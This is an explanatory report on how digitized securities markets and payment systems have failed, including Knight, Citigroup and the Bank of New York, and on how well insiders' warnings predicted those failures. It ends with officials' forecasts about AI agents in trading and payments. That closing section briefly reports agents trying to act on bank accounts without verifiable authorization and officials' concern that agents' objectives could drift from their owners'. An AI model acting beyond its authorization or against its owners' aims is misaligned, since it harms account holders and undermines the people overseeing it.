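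The rule left each broker to design its own controls and to be the first to judge them. Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that Knight met the rule. But most of those controls checked orders before they reached the router. Nobody asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned, and nothing compared the orders leaving it with the orders coming in. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks quoted prices based on test data. It fixed that system but did not examine others. The following March its chief executive signed the annual certificate the rule required, but because of a drafting error it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

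The rule required the right safeguard. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the router would have stopped almost at once if the $2 million limit on that account had blocked new orders. But the SEC examined the controls closely only after they had failed. In its first enforcement action under the rule, it announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

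Brokers also had a commercial reason to keep their checks light. After Knight's loss, the Chicago Fed (2012) observed that some brokers advertised how quickly they could check an order, and warned that others might loosen their checks to keep up.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup's London trading business had far more safeguards than Knight when one of its traders made a mistake on 2 May 2022. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that polices their safety, later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened.

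The trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units. Each unit cost about $7,684, which made the basket worth $444 billion. The trader then looked at a field that normally showed units multiplied by price. The price feed was down that morning, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right.

A window opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest came from soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of them with a single click. Another window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK."

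| Stage | Orders | Value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | 444 |
| Stopped by hard blocks when the trader entered it | 58 | 248 |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | 7 |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | 242 | 163 |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | 24.6 |
| Sold before the cancellation | 283, in part | 1.4 |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the mistaken basket, and the trader cancelled most of the rest before it traded. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. It would have lost much more if the trader had not chosen a program that spread the sale over the day, a form of pacing that Knight's router lacked.

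Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, though the New York desk had used one since 2013. Another control, which suspended trading in a stock after its price moved too far, took effect late. Citigroup had raised the control's threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

Human monitoring added almost nothing. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on the 284 alerts about oversized orders. Instead, it telephoned around the firm to find out why the market was falling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that a separate monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the basket.

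Citigroup's own auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody in Europe monitored how traders overrode soft blocks. They warned that "erroneous orders may be executed" and might disrupt the market, but did not predict the size or date of an error. The Prudential Regulation Authority wrote to firms the same month about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades, and told Citigroup in November that it had too few preventive checks. Citigroup drew up 59 remedies by March 2021 and fixed most of the problems its auditors had found, but it did not add the missing limit on baskets until 13 May 2022, eleven days after the error.

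Citigroup had also come close to repeating Knight's failure. In 2021 its engineers switched off a redundant check, and because of a bug, this also disabled the control that blocked duplicate orders. That May, its router generated more than a million orders in a single stock, at about 600 a second. An exchange noticed before Citigroup did, because the disabled control was the one that would have alerted the firm's monitors.

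### Kill switches

A kill switch lets a firm or an exchange cancel a trader's orders and cut off new ones at once. The *Chicago Fed Letter* of October 2012 listed it among four safeguards that might have reduced losses like Knight's, along with limits on the number of orders sent in a given time, the size of a position during the day, and the money a firm could lose. Since January 2018, European Union rules have required exchanges and firms that trade by computer to have a kill switch.

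Somebody still has to decide to use a shutdown control. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, although one trading group had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies if their losses passed a limit. During Citigroup's runaway orders in 2021, the technical staff sought the trading desk's approval before cancelling them. In 2022, a Citigroup trader needed several attempts to cancel a mistaken basket of orders.

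Automatic limits avoid this delay, but they can shut down a healthy firm's trading in a volatile market. On 6 May 2010, such shutdowns took buyers out of the market when sellers most needed them.

### The Bank of New York, 21 November 1985

Stopping a computer doesn't help firms that need it running. In 1985 the Bank of New York was one of four banks that cleared most trades in US government securities for the big Wall Street brokers. It received the securities from the seller and passed them on to the buyer over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's electronic transfer system.

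Fedwire paid for securities at the moment of delivery. If a seller delivered $10 million of bonds to the Bank of New York, Fedwire took $10 million from the bank's account and paid the seller. The bank sent the bonds on to the buyer, usually soon afterward, and got its $10 million back. In between, the bank was overdrawn at the Federal Reserve. This was routine, and bankers called it a daylight overdraft. If the bank could receive bonds but not send them, its overdraft grew with every delivery.

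*Discount Window Lending* (Ennis and Price, 2015) reconstructs what happened. On Wednesday 20 November the bank processed a record number of transfers. A flaw in its recently installed software caused a failure at 32,000 transactions, which damaged the database that told the bank where to send each bond. Early on Thursday the bank sent the New York Fed what looked like a routine message that it was still finishing the previous day's work. The New York Fed learned of a software problem at about 11:30 a.m. but did not learn until the afternoon that the bank could not deliver securities.

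By 2:15 p.m. the overdraft was more than $20 billion, and the bank expected to be working again between 6 and 7 p.m. At 8:30 p.m. the overdraft was nearly $30 billion. The New York Fed kept Fedwire open until after 2 a.m. so that the bank could deliver what bonds it could and borrow from other banks. The Fed then lent the bank the remaining $22.6 billion, one and a half times the bank's total assets and the largest such loan the Fed had ever made. The bank repaid it the next day with $5 million in interest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Tells of $30-Billion Bank 'Glitch'*.

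Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve's chairman, defended the loan to Congress three weeks later. In *Statement by Paul A. Volcker* (1985), he argued that without the loan other firms would have run short of cash and the trouble could have become "a chain reaction of losses." Good collateral, mostly government securities, covered the whole loan.

Ennis and Price questioned whether the Federal Reserve needed to step in. They reasoned that everyone in the clearing system deals under contract, so brokers can demand lower fees from an unreliable bank or move to another. If brokers expect a rescue, they have no reason to do either, and the bank has less reason to pay for backup computers. This is a fair point about the next failure but a weaker objection to the loan itself, because firms waiting for bonds or money from the Bank of New York's customers had not chosen that bank. The effect on other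 firms was briefly tested on the Friday, when the overdraft began to grow again and the New York Fed refused transfers to the bank for about an hour and a half. Other firms then became less willing or able to transfer securities among themselves.

Volcker thought a special penalty rate might be justified when a bank's own computer problems forced it to borrow so much. The Federal Reserve's *Policy to deal with exceptionally large borrowings from discount window* (1986) followed in May.

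### What officials expected in 1985

Officials had worried about daylight overdrafts all year, but they were thinking of bankruptcy. Six weeks before the failure, Silas Keehn, president of the Chicago Fed, gave a speech to bankers about the payment system. According to his notes (Keehn 1985), he said that computers had let payments grow from twice the country's yearly output in 1950 to 45 times by 1984, and that payment technology had moved well ahead of risk controls. Overdrafts reached $110 billion to $120 billion on a typical day. Keehn feared that an "adverse event" could hit the whole financial system, and his example was the collapse of the German bank Herstatt.

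Mengle, an economist at the Richmond Fed, had analyzed the same danger that spring in *Daylight Overdrafts and Payments System Risks*. The paper explained how one bank's failure to pay could leave others unable to pay, and pointed out that the Federal Reserve bore the risk on Fedwire without charging for it. Mengle also saw that lending to the failing bank itself would give other banks little reason to watch whom they dealt with. The New York Fed made that kind of loan in November.

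Both gave partial warnings. They identified the right weak point and the right lender, but the Bank of New York was solvent, and its trouble came from software. The remedy did not address software failures either. From March 1986 banks were to set caps on their overdrafts, and the Federal Reserve would check afterward whether they had exceeded them. A cap checked only afterward could not have stopped an overdraft that grew because the bank's computer was broken.

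Volcker told Congress that computer interruptions were "not unusual" and typically delayed business by minutes or hours. Experience with these short interruptions probably made a long one harder to imagine. Most faults leave the records intact, so operators restart the machine and carry on. But the fault at the Bank of New York destroyed the information that its staff needed to recover, and the bank wrongly estimated twice in one day when it would be ready.

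It was just as hard to guess where the failure would occur, because the flaw had no effect until volume reached 32,000 transactions. The bank could have found the flaw by testing the new software at a higher volume than it had yet handled. Instead, the first real test came on a busy day in 1985, as it had when brokers rushed to adopt computers in the 1960s.

### Outages since then

The same bank lost both of its main computer centers for bond trades, a few blocks from the World Trade Center, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also had a processing center in New Jersey, but many of the communication lines were down. An executive at a firm that processed government securities told Time about sending the records of $400 billion in bond deals to the bank by taxi.

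Axios' *America's creaky payments infrastructure is showing cracks* (2021) reported that in February 2021 an "operational error" at the Federal Reserve stopped Fedwire, the Fed's check service and ACH, the network that carries most transfers in and out of American bank accounts. The services returned the same day. For much of 27 February 2025, a hardware fault stopped both T2, which banks in the euro area use to settle large payments, and the linked system for settling securities.

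On the night of 27 November 2025 the cooling failed at the data center near Chicago that houses the CME's trading computers. Futures trading, already light because of the American Thanksgiving holiday, stopped for more than ten hours. The CME had sold the building to a data-center company in 2016 and rented space in it, so traders around the world depended on a landlord's cooling equipment. The CME had a backup site but did not move trading there because it expected the interruption to be short.

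Any operator would have agreed beforehand that such outages could happen, since backup sites exist to handle them. That general expectation counts at most as a partial warning, because it did not cover which component would fail or how long repairs would take. Switching to a backup is also risky, since orders or payments in progress may be lost or processed twice. An operator who expects the main system back within an hour therefore has good reason to wait, but the outage may last many hours.

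## Which warnings proved right, and why many changed little

Insiders foresaw many of the harms that followed the digitizing of securities markets, but their warnings were seldom forceful or detailed enough to prevent those harms. The table lists their forecasts by harm. A dash in the last column means there was no warning to act on.

| Harm | Who made the forecast | When | Grade | Did anyone act in time? |
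|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork backlog, 1967–70 | William Claflin, NASD | 1961 | Full warning | No |
| Same | SEC's Special Study | 1963 | Full warning | In part |
| Same | SEC and exchange officials, who saw only isolated bad firms | Until 1969 | Miss | – |
| Late deliveries ruining brokers in a falling market | James Day, Midwest exchange | 1963 | False alarm | Yes, the backlog shrank first |
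| A second backlog | *Wall Street Journal* | 1970 | False alarm | Yes, brokers had prepared |
| Computer costs that outlasted the boom | Pinkerton | 1957 | Full warning | Some firms put off computers |
| Botched computer conversions | Pinkerton | 1957 | Partial warning | Many firms cut corners |
| Brokers' vanishing capital | Officials who had praised it | 1963 | Miss | – |
| A New York depository monopoly | Regional bankers and brokers | 1970 | Partial warning | Yes, for some years |
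| Slower shareholder voting | Depository users and companies | Early 1970s | False alarm | Yes |
| Lost rights at Dell, 2013 | SEC | 1976 | Partial warning | In federal rules only |
| Excess claims at Dole, 2013 | Nobody | – | Miss | – |
| Failed Australian settlement system | Brokers | By 2022 | Partial warning | Launch delayed, design kept |
| Crash of 1987 | Jacobs | Early 1980s | Partial warning | No |
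| Same | John Dingell, congressman | January 1987 | Partial warning | No |
| Same | Cox, SEC commissioner | February 1987 | Miss | – |
| Same | SEC's description of a cascade | 1987 | Full warning | No |
| Same | Sanford Grossman | August 1987 | Full warning | No |
| Payment gridlock, October 1987 | Nobody | – | Miss | – |
| Collapse of a clearing house | GAO | 1990 | False alarm | In part |
| Cross-border margin calls, 2016 | Office of Technology Assessment | 1990 | Partial warning | No international regulator followed |
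| Bank of New York failure, 1985 | Keehn and Mengle | 1985 | Partial warning | Yes, against bankruptcy |
| Flash crashes | Fischer Black | 1971 | Miss | – |
| Same | Office of Technology Assessment | 1990 | Partial warning | Regulators stayed separate |
| Same | Richard Bookstaber | 2007 | Full warning | No |
| Same | Ted Kaufman, James Brigagliano, SEC | 2009–10 | Partial warning | SEC asked for comments |
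| Runaway program at Knight, 2012 | Chicago Fed | 2010 | Full warning | Yes, with a loose rule |
| Citigroup's mistaken basket, 2022 | Its own auditors | 2020 | Full warning | In part |

Eight of the 28 entries are full warnings. Seven of those came from people whose job was to study or check the system, such as accountants, economists and auditors. None is known to have given a date, and only the Chicago Fed gave even a rough size. Most of the reassurances came from officials responsible for the markets.

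The grades understate how often warnings helped, because in all four false alarms someone had acted against the danger. The table is also built mostly from disasters, so it leaves out many predictions of harm that never happened, three of which are well documented.

### The year 2000

To save computer memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), Thomas recalled fears that power and water would fail and bank records would vanish. American government and business spent about $100 billion preparing, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem.

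The committee counted hundreds of faults but no serious disruption. In finance, some merchants who had not installed a free upgrade charged customers' cards twice, the Hong Kong Futures Exchange miscalculated options prices, and the Tokyo Stock Exchange had errors in a back-office system. The committee could not verify every case, but it judged that the money had been well spent.

In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist Quiggin (2004) concluded that most of the Y2K effort was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems, yet it had no significant trouble. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, but nobody reported the failure of a critical system that year. Quiggin argued that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was therefore also zero, and that most organizations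 should have waited and repaired what broke.

Quiggin had already published skeptical newspaper columns in 1998 and 1999. Three weeks before January 1, 2000, *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) also gave reasons not to panic, drawing on the Cambridge computer scientist's examination of systems across the university's 150 or so departments and colleges.

Defenders of the spending reply that unprepared countries benefited from work done elsewhere. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* makes this case, and the Senate committee noted that latecomers could use American tools and experience. Quiggin answered that if copying was so cheap, Australia should have copied too instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion.

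Some of the danger was real. In a Gulf Times article, Thomas described a medical screening program that had worked for a decade but went wrong in January 2000, so women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Thomas believes that repairs prevented tens of thousands of failures, but concedes that some suppliers sold unnecessary upgrades.

The warnings correctly predicted that uncorrected programs would give wrong answers, and repairs averted much of the harm. The forecast that systems would fail together and bring down others was a false alarm. Its largest error was about chips built into equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail, but tests later in 1999 suggested that only 0.001% would. Banks and clearing houses were right to repair their systems early because they depend on dates to calculate interest and settlement. Quiggin also made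 an exception for critical systems.

### One-day settlement

When the SEC cut the settlement cycle for American shares to one day in May 2024, brokers had less time to match trades and recall shares they had lent. Firms surveyed beforehand expected the rate of failed trades to rise from 2.9% to 4.1% (Mandl, 2024, *Failed Wall Street trades rate roughly stable under faster settlement*). Bloomberg Intelligence analysts expected failed deliveries to rise from $879 million to $2.6 billion for stocks and from $1.3 billion to $6.7 billion for exchange-traded funds.

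The analysts also explained how this could happen. Only 69% of large investors' trades were meeting the new deadline for confirming details, and one of the analysts, Larry Tabb, told Global Trading there was a good chance the other 31% would fail. He added that the share meeting the deadline would have to rise a lot to avoid serious trouble.

The share of trades confirmed by the deadline rose from 73% in January to nearly 95% after the switch to faster settlement, according to DTCC (2024). In NSCC's main system, an average of 2.01% of positions failed to settle on time in May before the switch. Reuters' *Wall Street trade failure rate rise in third day of faster settlement* (2024) reported that the rate jumped to 2.71% on the third day. It averaged 2.12% in July. NSCC also needed 23% less money in its clearing fund. DTCC helped lead the change and had an interest in its success, but the Ontario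 Securities Commission (2025), a regulator, likewise found no significant change in Canadian fails through June 2025.

The predicted surge in fails did not happen, and preparation was probably the main reason. Some costs may have moved elsewhere, because foreign investors need dollars a day sooner while currency trades normally still take two days. One European bank blamed the change for a 50% rise in failed currency trades, but industry groups disputed this, according to WatersTechnology's *Row breaks out over cause of FX settlement fails*. In a 2024 Citigroup survey, firms said the switch had affected every area, including fails, more than they had expected. A year later, the share reporting a significant effect on funding had fallen from 49% to 25%, according to Citi's *Securities Services Evolution 2025* (2025).

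### Trading around the clock

In June 1990 the New York Stock Exchange, fearing it would lose business to London and Tokyo, announced a five-step plan to prepare for 24-hour trading by 2000. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that competition would eventually force American exchanges to trade electronically outside normal hours. The Roanoke Times' *STOCKS AROUND THE CLOCK ABOUT TO BREAK TRADITION* (1990) reported plans for auctions at 8 p.m., midnight and 5 a.m. starting in 1991. A year earlier, the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Finds No Interest in Extending Trading Hours* had reported that the exchange found no demand for longer hours.

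In June 1999 the New York Stock Exchange put off extending its main trading day for at least another year. *NYSE to wait till next year* (Keaten, 1999) reported that the exchange's chairman wanted to deal first with the year 2000 problem and the change to decimal prices. Preparing for the year 2000 problem thus helped delay longer trading hours, which had also been predicted.

Nasdaq, the New York exchange's Arca platform and others scheduled trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, to begin on the night of 6 December 2026. Brokers and private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up only 0.8% of volume in the second quarter of that year, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026).

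The officials of 1990 had evidence of demand for night trading. They estimated that investors traded 15 million to 20 million shares a day outside the exchange's hours, about a tenth of its own volume. But some people told the Office of Technology Assessment that American firms often made these trades at home and reported them through London. The traders may therefore have wanted to avoid New York's rules more than they wanted to trade at night.

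### How accurate are long-range forecasts?

Few researchers have measured the accuracy of technology forecasts, because they have to wait decades and many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 2002, Richard Albright assessed a 1967 list of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000. Judges rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely, although about 80% of those in computing and communications met that standard.

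Kahn and Wiener had to predict what engineers would build. Market forecasts also depend on how investors and firms respond, and insiders were often far off even on simple quantities and dates. The New York exchange's planners repeatedly underestimated how fast trading would grow, while the forecasts about chips, one-day settlement and 24-hour trading overestimated either the harm or the speed of change.

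### Five explanations for the misses

Incentives explain much of the neglect. Brokers in the 1960s rewarded sales and underfunded their back offices, and some later brokers advertised how quickly they could check an order. Before 2000, however, incentives encouraged managers to overspend on preventing date-related computer faults. Quiggin pointed out that a manager who proposed to wait and fix faults as they arose would gain little by being right and could face a lawsuit if wrong. Nobody would blame a manager who overspent, because a New Year without faults would look like success. Incentives don't explain every oversight, since the SEC staff who studied share registration in 1976 had no sales to protect and still missed the danger of duplicate claims.

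Divided regulation could explain why warnings changed little before the 1987 crash, when one agency oversaw stocks and another oversaw futures. It could also explain the Dell case, where federal rules and Delaware law differed on who held the shares. It doesn't explain the Bank of New York's computer failure, because the Federal Reserve alone set the overdraft policy and prepared for a different kind of problem.

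Many planners prepared for more volume without asking how people would behave under stress. In February 1988 John Phelan, the chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, said that before the 1987 crash the exchange had planned for a peak of 420 million to 450 million shares a day, over two and a half times the average. He denied that the planning was at fault. The volume forecast was defensible, but extra capacity would only have brought more sell orders to dealers who were running out of money.

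Nasdaq's system for small orders failed through a similar oversight. Its designers had it stop trading a stock when the best bid reached or passed the lowest offer, and wait for a dealer to step in. During the crash, quotations lagged so far behind prices that the system often stopped trading, and some dealers were ignoring their telephones. Other failures had more ordinary causes. The Bank of New York could have found its fault by testing at higher volume, and Knight's program sent out unintended orders because it was installed incorrectly.

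Insiders most often missed side effects because they studied the parts of a system but not how those parts interacted. This accounts for the payment gridlock of 1987, the lost rights at Dell and the excess claims at Dole. Leinweber (2011), in *Why we still can't prevent flash crashes*, wrote that the world's linked electronic markets "were not designed — they just happened." It took months to begin to understand a single incident, and nobody could simulate the next one. Neglect of interaction is a weaker explanation for Knight and Citigroup, whose worst faults lay inside one firm. It also cannot explain why people ignored Grossman, whose subject was interaction.

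The last explanation, vagueness, fits Kaufman and Bookstaber, who gave regulators no particular rule to change. But Citigroup's auditors said specifically what was wrong, and the firm still left a gap in its controls.

Interaction therefore best explains why insiders failed to see a danger, while incentives better explain why firms neglected dangers that someone had pointed out.

### Perrow's normal accidents

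In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a theory of why some systems have accidents that even the people who study them fail to prevent. He rated systems on two scales. The first is how complex their interactions are. A breakdown on an assembly line affects the next station in a visible order, while one part of a chemical plant can affect another in ways that operators did not plan and cannot observe. The second is how tightly the parts are coupled. People have time to stop and improvise in a loosely coupled system, but not in a tightly coupled one.

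A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident in which two or more small faults combine, the operators misread what they see, and the process moves on before they understand it. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the design, even if they are rare. Safety devices may not help, since each one adds another part that can interact with the rest. It is also hard to decide who should be in charge, because complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow central orders at once.

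The paperwork backlog was complex but loosely coupled, because certificates took days to move and a clerk could still catch a mistake. Computers removed most of those delays. The crash of May 2010 fits the theory well, and so do the new problems caused in August 2015 by safeguards adopted after the crash. The CME's five-second trading pause during the 2010 crash worked by briefly loosening the coupling.

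The theory is limited as a forecasting tool because it gives no dates, and it is easier to call a system complex after an accident than before. Other scholars have pointed to organizations, such as aircraft carrier crews, that run dangerous systems for years with few accidents. People can also use the theory to excuse ordinary carelessness, such as Knight's failure to have a second person check eight servers. Perrow argued in 2010 that even the financial crisis of 2008 was not a normal accident, because executives had knowingly taken the risks.

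### MacKenzie's engine

Perrow's theory takes the system as given, whereas the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) that financial models can change the markets they describe. His main example is the option-pricing formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. At first, prices on Chicago's new options exchange often differed from the formula's. Traders then began carrying sheets of prices calculated from it, buying options that looked cheap and selling those that looked expensive. By the late 1970s, actual prices were usually within a few percent of the formula's. Cheaper trading and better computers may also have contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the change the formula caused.

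A model can also become less accurate as more people use it. Portfolio insurance came from the same mathematics, which assumes that a fund can trade continuously without moving the price. This was nearly true when few funds used the strategy. By October 1987, so many did that their own selling made the assumption false. Since the crash, options that protect against large falls have stayed more expensive than the original formula implies.

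MacKenzie's account shows why data from before a change can mislead honest forecasters. Cox based his 1987 reassurance mostly on evidence from markets in which few investors used portfolio insurance.

### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

Officials can fairly reply that they receive far more warnings than they can act on. Suppose an exchange hears 100 plausible warnings, each would cost $2 million to address, and only one comes true, causing a $150 million loss. Acting on all of them would cost $200 million, so ignoring them all would be cheaper. Hiring enough staff for the trading volume of 1968 would have looked just as wasteful to a broker in 1965, and much of the money spent preparing computers for the year 2000 was wasted.

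Acting on the warnings could be worthwhile if the exchange sorted them first. If it set aside those that described no specific mechanism and 20 remained, including the correct one, acting on all 20 would cost $40 million and prevent a loss of $150 million. Sorting this way would sometimes discard a correct warning, but engineers can test a mechanism that has been described to them.

Precautions can also cost much less than the reply assumes. Knight only needed to connect a limit it already had to a control that could block orders. A firm weighing the cost of a precaution also usually counts only its own losses. When Citigroup's mistaken basket trade caused prices to fall across Europe, investors who sold during the fall bore losses that never appeared in the bank's accounts.

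## What AI agents do in markets and payments, and what officials predict

Officials are now making forecasts about AI agents. Nobody yet knows whether these forecasts will prove right, but a reader can ask the same four questions about them as about the older ones. It also helps to know what agents do today, because most of the forecasts concern powers that few firms have given agents.

### What agents may do without approval

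An AI agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself, unlike the program that sold futures on 6 May 2010, which followed a fixed rule. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, reviewed the industry's use of AI in June 2026. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft for public comment, reported little evidence that anyone used generative AI, which produces text and other content, for fully autonomous trading. Some large banks and brokers had given traders research agents that compare hedging strategies using live market data. Firms were also exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare order instructions.

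Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, gave a similar account that month in the speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that autonomous trading with generative AI was still not widespread, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

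Surveys can make the technology look further along than it is. In a Cambridge survey cited in TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), 52% of industry respondents were adopting agents, including 29% who were only running pilots. A firm can truthfully say it has adopted agents when they only summarize research. JPMorgan's plans for 2026 included agents that run for hours, but the bank considered longer-running ones unready because of security concerns, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

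The FSB described one agent with real influence over payments, built by a large, unnamed international bank. The agent watches for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules for detecting them. Staff review every new rule before it takes effect. The agent helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year, though the FSB did not separate the agent's contribution from other causes. Staff do not approve individual payments, so one badly written rule that passed review could block payments by thousands of genuine customers.

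Exchanges use AI to look for market abuse. Market infrastructures, such as clearing houses and depositories, were exploring AI for detecting unusual transactions, reconciling records and running settlement. Some were also trying it for stress tests and to spot early signs that a member might default. Of these uses, only settlement would bring AI close to moving securities.

Agents have gone further in shopping. *Agentic Payments* (2026), by researchers at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, describes how much freedom an agent could have. At the low end, the customer sets the amount and the means of payment, and the agent only submits the order. At the high end, the agent chooses when and how to pay, and may start a payment because of a signal from another program, without asking anyone. The researchers expected customers to set limits in practice, such as a maximum amount, much as they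 do when they let a company collect a direct debit. Agent payments still had a small share of the market in September 2026, and most services were in testing or early use.

In most current services the customer still approves the purchase. The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *AI 동시 결제에 금융망 과부하 우려…유동성 압박 가능성*, described the shopping services of OpenAI and Google, and reported that the usual arrangement was for the AI to find a product and the user to approve the payment. Technology companies and card networks are building the means to drop that last step. Stephen T, an individual who answered the FSB's request for comments, listed three of them:

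- Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses digitally signed records of what the customer wants, what is in the cart and the payment itself.
- Mastercard's Agent Pay ties a payment credential to a particular agent.
- Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an agent identify itself with a digital signature.

| Area | What agents do | Stage in 2026 | What they may do without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Research, analysis | In use at some large firms | Gather and compare data |
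| Trading | Prepare orders | Exploratory | Little evidence of fully autonomous trading |
| Fraud control | Propose detection rules | In use at one large bank | Monitor and propose, but not adopt a rule |
| Clearing and settlement | Spot anomalies, reconcile records | Mostly exploratory | Settlement by AI is still an idea under study |
| Shopping and payments | Search, compare, fill a cart | Pilots and early use | Usually everything except the final payment |

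Some agents already go beyond these limits. Barr said large banks had found agents trying to act on retail accounts without authorization that the banks could verify. In these cases, a bank cannot easily tell a customer's agent from a thief's.

### One model, many traders

The most common forecast is herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once. Barr predicts that traders will rely on a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data, and so will respond to news in similar ways.

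Suppose ten funds hold $5 billion of stock each, and each has its own analysts. If one fund's analysts misread an economic report and the fund sells a tenth of its stock, the other nine may buy the $500 million it sells. If all ten funds rely on one model, an error in the model's analysis of the report could lead each of them to sell a tenth. They would then be selling $5 billion of stock between them, and the most likely buyers would also be selling. This resembles 1987, when insured funds were following much the same formula. Barr added that a flaw shared by many systems, or manipulated inputs, could disrupt markets in the same way.

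Breeden also worried that agents' objectives might drift from those their owners gave them, or from what the public needs. The danger grows in a crisis, when agents responding to the same trigger could amplify price swings.

The FSB treated herding mainly as a result of firms buying from the same suppliers. Better Markets, an advocacy group that favors tighter financial regulation, objected that this understates the problem and wanted the FSB to treat similar models and strategies as a danger to the financial system in their own right. The objection is sound, because funds can behave alike without sharing a supplier, as portfolio insurers did in 1987 while running their own programs.

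Relying on the same suppliers also means that an outage or a bad update can hit every customer at once. The FSB found that a few companies dominate cloud computing, chips and large AI models, and that some may change the model behind a service without telling the firms that use it. A bank could then be running a different agent from the one it tested. Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank, made a similar point about critical technology services on the same day as Barr's speech.

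Britain's government can place companies vital to the financial system under direct supervision as "critical third parties." According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), members of Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the finance ministry for not committing to give this status to the big AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026.

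#### A switch for the whole market

Breeden asked in June whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown." She raised this as a question to study and did not propose a design.

The earlier kill switches cut off one trader or one firm. Before using a switch for the whole market, somebody would have to work out within minutes that AI models, rather than bad news, were to blame. If the switch stopped only the agents, it would also remove any that were buying, as firms' automatic shutdowns removed buyers in May 2010. If it stopped all trading in one market, it could unsettle connected markets that stayed open, as the pause in sterling futures did in 2016. A switch could still be worth having, since the CME's brief pause in 2010 brought buyers back. But the exchange had written the rule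 for that pause in advance, and any computer could apply it.

### Deposits that leave in minutes

Barr's most specific forecast is about bank deposits. In *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), a speech he gave in Milan on 16 November 2026, he described AI agents that move their owners' money as soon as they detect a better interest rate or a sign of trouble. The Chinese news report by 金融界, *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026), adds that he feared runs lasting only minutes, too fast for banks to manage their cash or for regulators to step in.

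Suppose a bank has $50 billion of deposits and $10 billion it can turn into cash within an hour. Customers with $15 billion have told their AI agents to move their savings if the bank's share price falls by 10%. A false rumor then pushes the price down that far. If those customers had to act themselves, some would be asleep and some would wait for more news, so the money would leave over several days while the bank borrowed against its loans. Agents could request all $15 billion within minutes. The bank would run out of cash after paying $10 billion, although it was solvent, and news of the unpaid withdrawals would trigger more withdrawals by other customers' agents.

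Deposit insurance would reduce this danger, because insured customers have little reason to withdraw their money over a rumor. It wouldn't stop agents from moving money to accounts with higher rates. Customers would want agents to do this, and the first-order effect would be a gain for savers. The second-order effect would be that banks could no longer count on customers' inertia, which lets them fund loans lasting years with deposits that can be withdrawn at any time. Barr did not say how many customers would have to use agents before this mattered.

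His safeguards were clear consent for each specific action, technical limits on what an agent can do, and constraints based on both rules and values. Requiring consent for each action would slow a run considerably, since every customer would have to wake up and agree. But it would also take away much of the reason for having an agent, and companies are working to remove that step.

### Payments that arrive together

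Korea's Financial Security Institute warned in November 2026, according to 이's report, that agents responding to the same conditions could send their payments simultaneously. That would burden the payment network and raise the amount of cash banks need at that moment. If 200,000 agents are waiting for the same airline to cut a fare to $300, the cut could produce $60 million of payments in a minute. A network might handle that easily, but the payments could also come on a day that was already busy, like the day the Bank of New York's software failed in 1985.

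The Bundesbank's researchers listed other dangers, including wrong decisions, manipulation, herding and unclear liability. They traced some of these to the probabilistic behavior of agents built on language models. A conventional payment program always gives the same output for the same input, but an agent may not, so its owner may be unable to reproduce a mistake or explain it to a court. The researchers also found that the technical standards for these payments were concentrating on a few platforms and that Europe was becoming dependent on foreign providers.

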